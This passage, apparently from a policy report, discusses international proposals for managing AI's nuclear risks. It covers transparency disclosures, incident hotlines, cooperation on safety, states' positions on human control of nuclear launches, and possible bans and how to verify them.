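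Kaspersen and King put more emphasis on industry, because it had created much of the technology. They wanted technical experts to sit on UN bodies, as such experts do at the organization that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. They also suggested that companies and universities should not wait to be invited to take part. In 2019, they found that new technology came up in talks on nuclear risk in the NPT review and the UN Disarmament Commission only in connection with cyberattacks.

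Since SIPRI's project, states have raised the nuclear risks of AI in several international forums. In April 2025 the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states that favour nuclear disarmament, warned in a paper for the 2026 NPT review conference that design flaws, biased data and misuse of AI could contribute to nuclear use. Other states without nuclear weapons had raised similar concerns in papers in 2023 and 2024. In June 2024, experts from the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT held an online roundtable on AI and nuclear weapons. Governments also discuss the subject at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Many organizations had been calling for such talks, so the timing does not show that SIPRI's project caused them.

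Companies are involved, though mostly with their own governments. Su and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Microsoft with the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and a project in which Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency built software to identify dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The Anthropic project helps stop weapons knowledge from spreading, but it does little to show what could go wrong if a similar model advised a president.

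States agree that AI is risky but have not agreed on which uses are dangerous. Su and colleagues suggested that nuclear-armed states name the specific features of AI systems they found destabilizing, and that a UN study could collect their answers. The answers would probably reveal disagreements. For example, American officials might worry most about Russian nuclear drones, and Chinese officials about American sensors.

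### Openness about software that nobody can inspect

Greater openness is meant to deal with misperception. Boulanin and colleagues proposed three sets of disclosures:

- **About AI in general:** a national strategy, and guidance on testing and cybersecurity.
- **About military AI:** doctrines that explain how the armed forces will and will not use it, some information about research projects, and one official whom other governments can contact.
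- **About AI in nuclear forces:** how AI fits into plans to modernize them, how people control it in early warning, and a guarantee that no machine can order a launch.

They also wanted states to announce harmless activities that a rival might misread, such as exercises or uncrewed surveys of the seabed.

A government can publish a reassuring document whatever its software does. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a state keeps people in control of its nuclear weapons. If a state that does this would promise to do so 90 per cent of the time, and a state that does not would make the same promise 50 per cent of the time, the promise should raise the rival's estimate to about 88 per cent. If both kinds of state were equally likely to make the promise, the estimate would stay at 80 per cent.

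Disclosures are more convincing when they would be awkward for a dishonest state. One example is the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which Boulanin and colleagues recommended as a model. Thousands of people have to follow it when they design and buy weapons, so the department could not easily ignore it without being noticed. A speech by a general is much less convincing. But the directive describes a procedure, and outsiders still cannot check how well any particular program works.

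Kozyulin thought the Vienna Document was still a key instrument but needed updating. Under it, European and Central Asian states exchange information on their weapons, including how many of each type they have and where they plan to deploy them. States could report their uncrewed vehicles under an updated version, but other governments would learn much less about the vehicles' autonomy, which depends on software they cannot see.

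Governments have published more since 2020, though not much about nuclear forces. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States said it would keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. In February 2025 the British Ministry of Defence told Parliament, without giving details, that research on the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. Russia has objected to any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" in autonomous weapons.

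Older transparency measures have meanwhile disappeared. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, required inspections and regular data exchanges. Boulanin and colleagues warned that it was due to expire in 2021. The two countries extended it for five years, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ended in February 2026. It never covered AI, but it gave each side facts about the other's forces that neither had to take on trust. Without those facts, claims about software are even harder to put in context.

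Direct contact may do more. Su and colleagues proposed hotlines for incidents involving AI and thought they would be particularly useful between India and Pakistan. A hotline can help explain a lost drone, but it is too slow for some emergencies. After the fighting in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. An agreement between the two countries not to put nuclear warheads on certain missiles could be more useful, although it would be difficult to verify.

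The United States and China have gone further than most. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). China called it simply an AI dialogue in its statement. The next exchange is due by November. If the channel covers military systems, it would provide the kind of contact that Boulanin and colleagues recommended.

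### Working together on safety and arms control

No nuclear power wants its warning software to fail unpredictably or terrorists to obtain AI weapons. Boulanin and colleagues therefore proposed joint research on testing AI, keeping it away from terrorists, and using it to verify treaties. They also suggested a way for underwater vehicles to identify themselves as friendly or hostile, though they thought states were less likely to cooperate on this. Such a system would address the scenario of the drone lost near Murmansk, in which Russia could not tell what it had found.

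Avin and Amadae made the strongest case for helping an enemy secure its nuclear systems. They argued that the United States could suffer most if Russia's nuclear command system malfunctioned or was hacked, so it benefits when that system is secure. They wanted nuclear powers to share defensive technology and good practice in cybersecurity. Su and colleagues pointed to earlier cooperation on permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

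The comparison with locks is imperfect because a lock makes a weapon safer without making it more dangerous to an enemy, while better methods for testing AI could also help a rival build drones that hunt submarines more reliably. Governments may therefore find it easier to share lessons from accidents than testing methods, and easier to cooperate on verification than on anything that improves weapons.

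Rival states have made little progress together. Nearly all the practical projects that Su and colleagues describe are national, such as the American work on the stockpile and the Chinese inspection robots. They suggested that states already cooperating on strategic matters could develop a shared method of assessing AI risks. That would be a start, but rivals are more likely than allies to misread one another.

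### Limits on AI, and what human control means

Boulanin and colleagues considered limits on which systems states develop and on how states use them. Workshop participants thought it neither feasible nor desirable to limit military AI the way older treaties limited missiles, because the technology has too many uses and changes too quickly. States had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 and still disagreed about which features should concern them.

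The exception was a machine with full control of nuclear launches, an idea that made every participant uncomfortable. Boulanin and colleagues thought states might agree to ban it, since they could still use AI for everything else. They also suggested requiring states to keep meaningful human control over any decision to launch.

Kozyulin, writing about autonomous weapons in general, thought a political declaration would be easiest, because it could prepare the way for verification and binding rules. A code of conduct could then set out what was allowed. He cited the Tallinn Manual, in which legal experts explained how existing international law applies to cyber operations, as an example of how to handle a disruptive technology. He saw a complete ban as a distant possibility.

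So far states have only made declarations. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American account added that both saw "the need to consider carefully the potential risks" of military AI. The Blueprint for Action, produced at the REAIM summit two months earlier, had a similar line on human control. The table shows where the nine nuclear-armed states stood when Su and colleagues reviewed them in October 2025.

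| State | Position on human control over nuclear use |
|---|---|
| United States | Promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review, a joint paper with France and the United Kingdom, the REAIM blueprint and the statement with China |
| United Kingdom, France | Promised in the 2022 joint paper and the REAIM blueprint |
| China | Affirmed in the 2024 statement with the United States |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the REAIM blueprint |
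| Russia | No clear official position, though the commander of its missile forces said in 2024 that replacing people in nuclear decisions was "currently impractical" |
| India, Israel, North Korea | No clear official position |

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It came through the First Committee, the forum Boulanin and colleagues had preferred. The United States and Russia voted against it, so a government can support human control in its own statements and still reject a UN text on the subject.

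These promises don't specify whether a person must approve each action ("human in the loop") or may only watch and intervene ("human on the loop"). The 2022 joint paper covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, but no government has said which actions those are. Su and colleagues cite experts who argue that, without clear standards, such promises offer only an illusion of safety.

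The debate on autonomous weapons offers a starting point. A 2024 UN report summarized states' views that operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to use their judgement, limit the weapon's targets and operating time, change its mission, and switch it off. Officials could turn most of these requirements into questions about nuclear warning software, such as whether an officer can see the raw sensor data or has time to reject the program's conclusion. The ability to switch a weapon off is harder to transfer, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. A nuclear version would have to focus on the decision to launch and on weapons such as Poseidon that travel for days.

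Some governments without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. Their officials worry that a promise to keep people in control suggests that a nuclear attack is acceptable if a person orders it. The United States therefore left the promise out of an updated political declaration on military AI in 2023, when it wanted other countries to sign. The concern is understandable, but omitting the promise does not make people less likely to order a nuclear attack, and a text could state that it does not endorse any use of nuclear weapons.

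Verification is the hardest objection to answer. To confirm that a command system has no automatic launch mode, inspectors would have to read its code, and Boulanin and colleagues doubted that any nuclear power would allow this. They suggested following the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The precedent is discouraging, since the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

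A state would have less to gain by cheating on a ban on automated launch than on a ban on biological weapons, which still work when kept secret, because a secret retaliation system deters nobody. States would still be tempted to cheat, though, as the secrecy around Perimetr showed. A ban would probably restrain governments that already see automation as dangerous more than a leader who expects to be killed in the first minutes of a war.

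Su and colleagues suggested a broader ban on autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. It might have to include vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise avoid it by calling its vehicles conventional. That would make the ban harder for states to accept, because it would affect ordinary drones that armed forces increasingly want. Su and colleagues thought no autonomous nuclear system was yet in operation, which would make this a better time to negotiate than after several states had deployed one. Russia's agreement is doubtful because it is working on Poseidon.

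Rules about behaviour avoid part of the problem because no one has to read code to check compliance. Boulanin and colleagues suggested keeping autonomous surveillance vehicles out of certain areas or limiting how long they could operate, and agreeing not to use AI for cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Su and colleagues cite a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, and a voluntary naval code from 2014 that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. If a navy found a rival's drone in a closed area, it would know that the rival had broken the agreement or lost control of the drone, although finding the drone could be difficult underwater.
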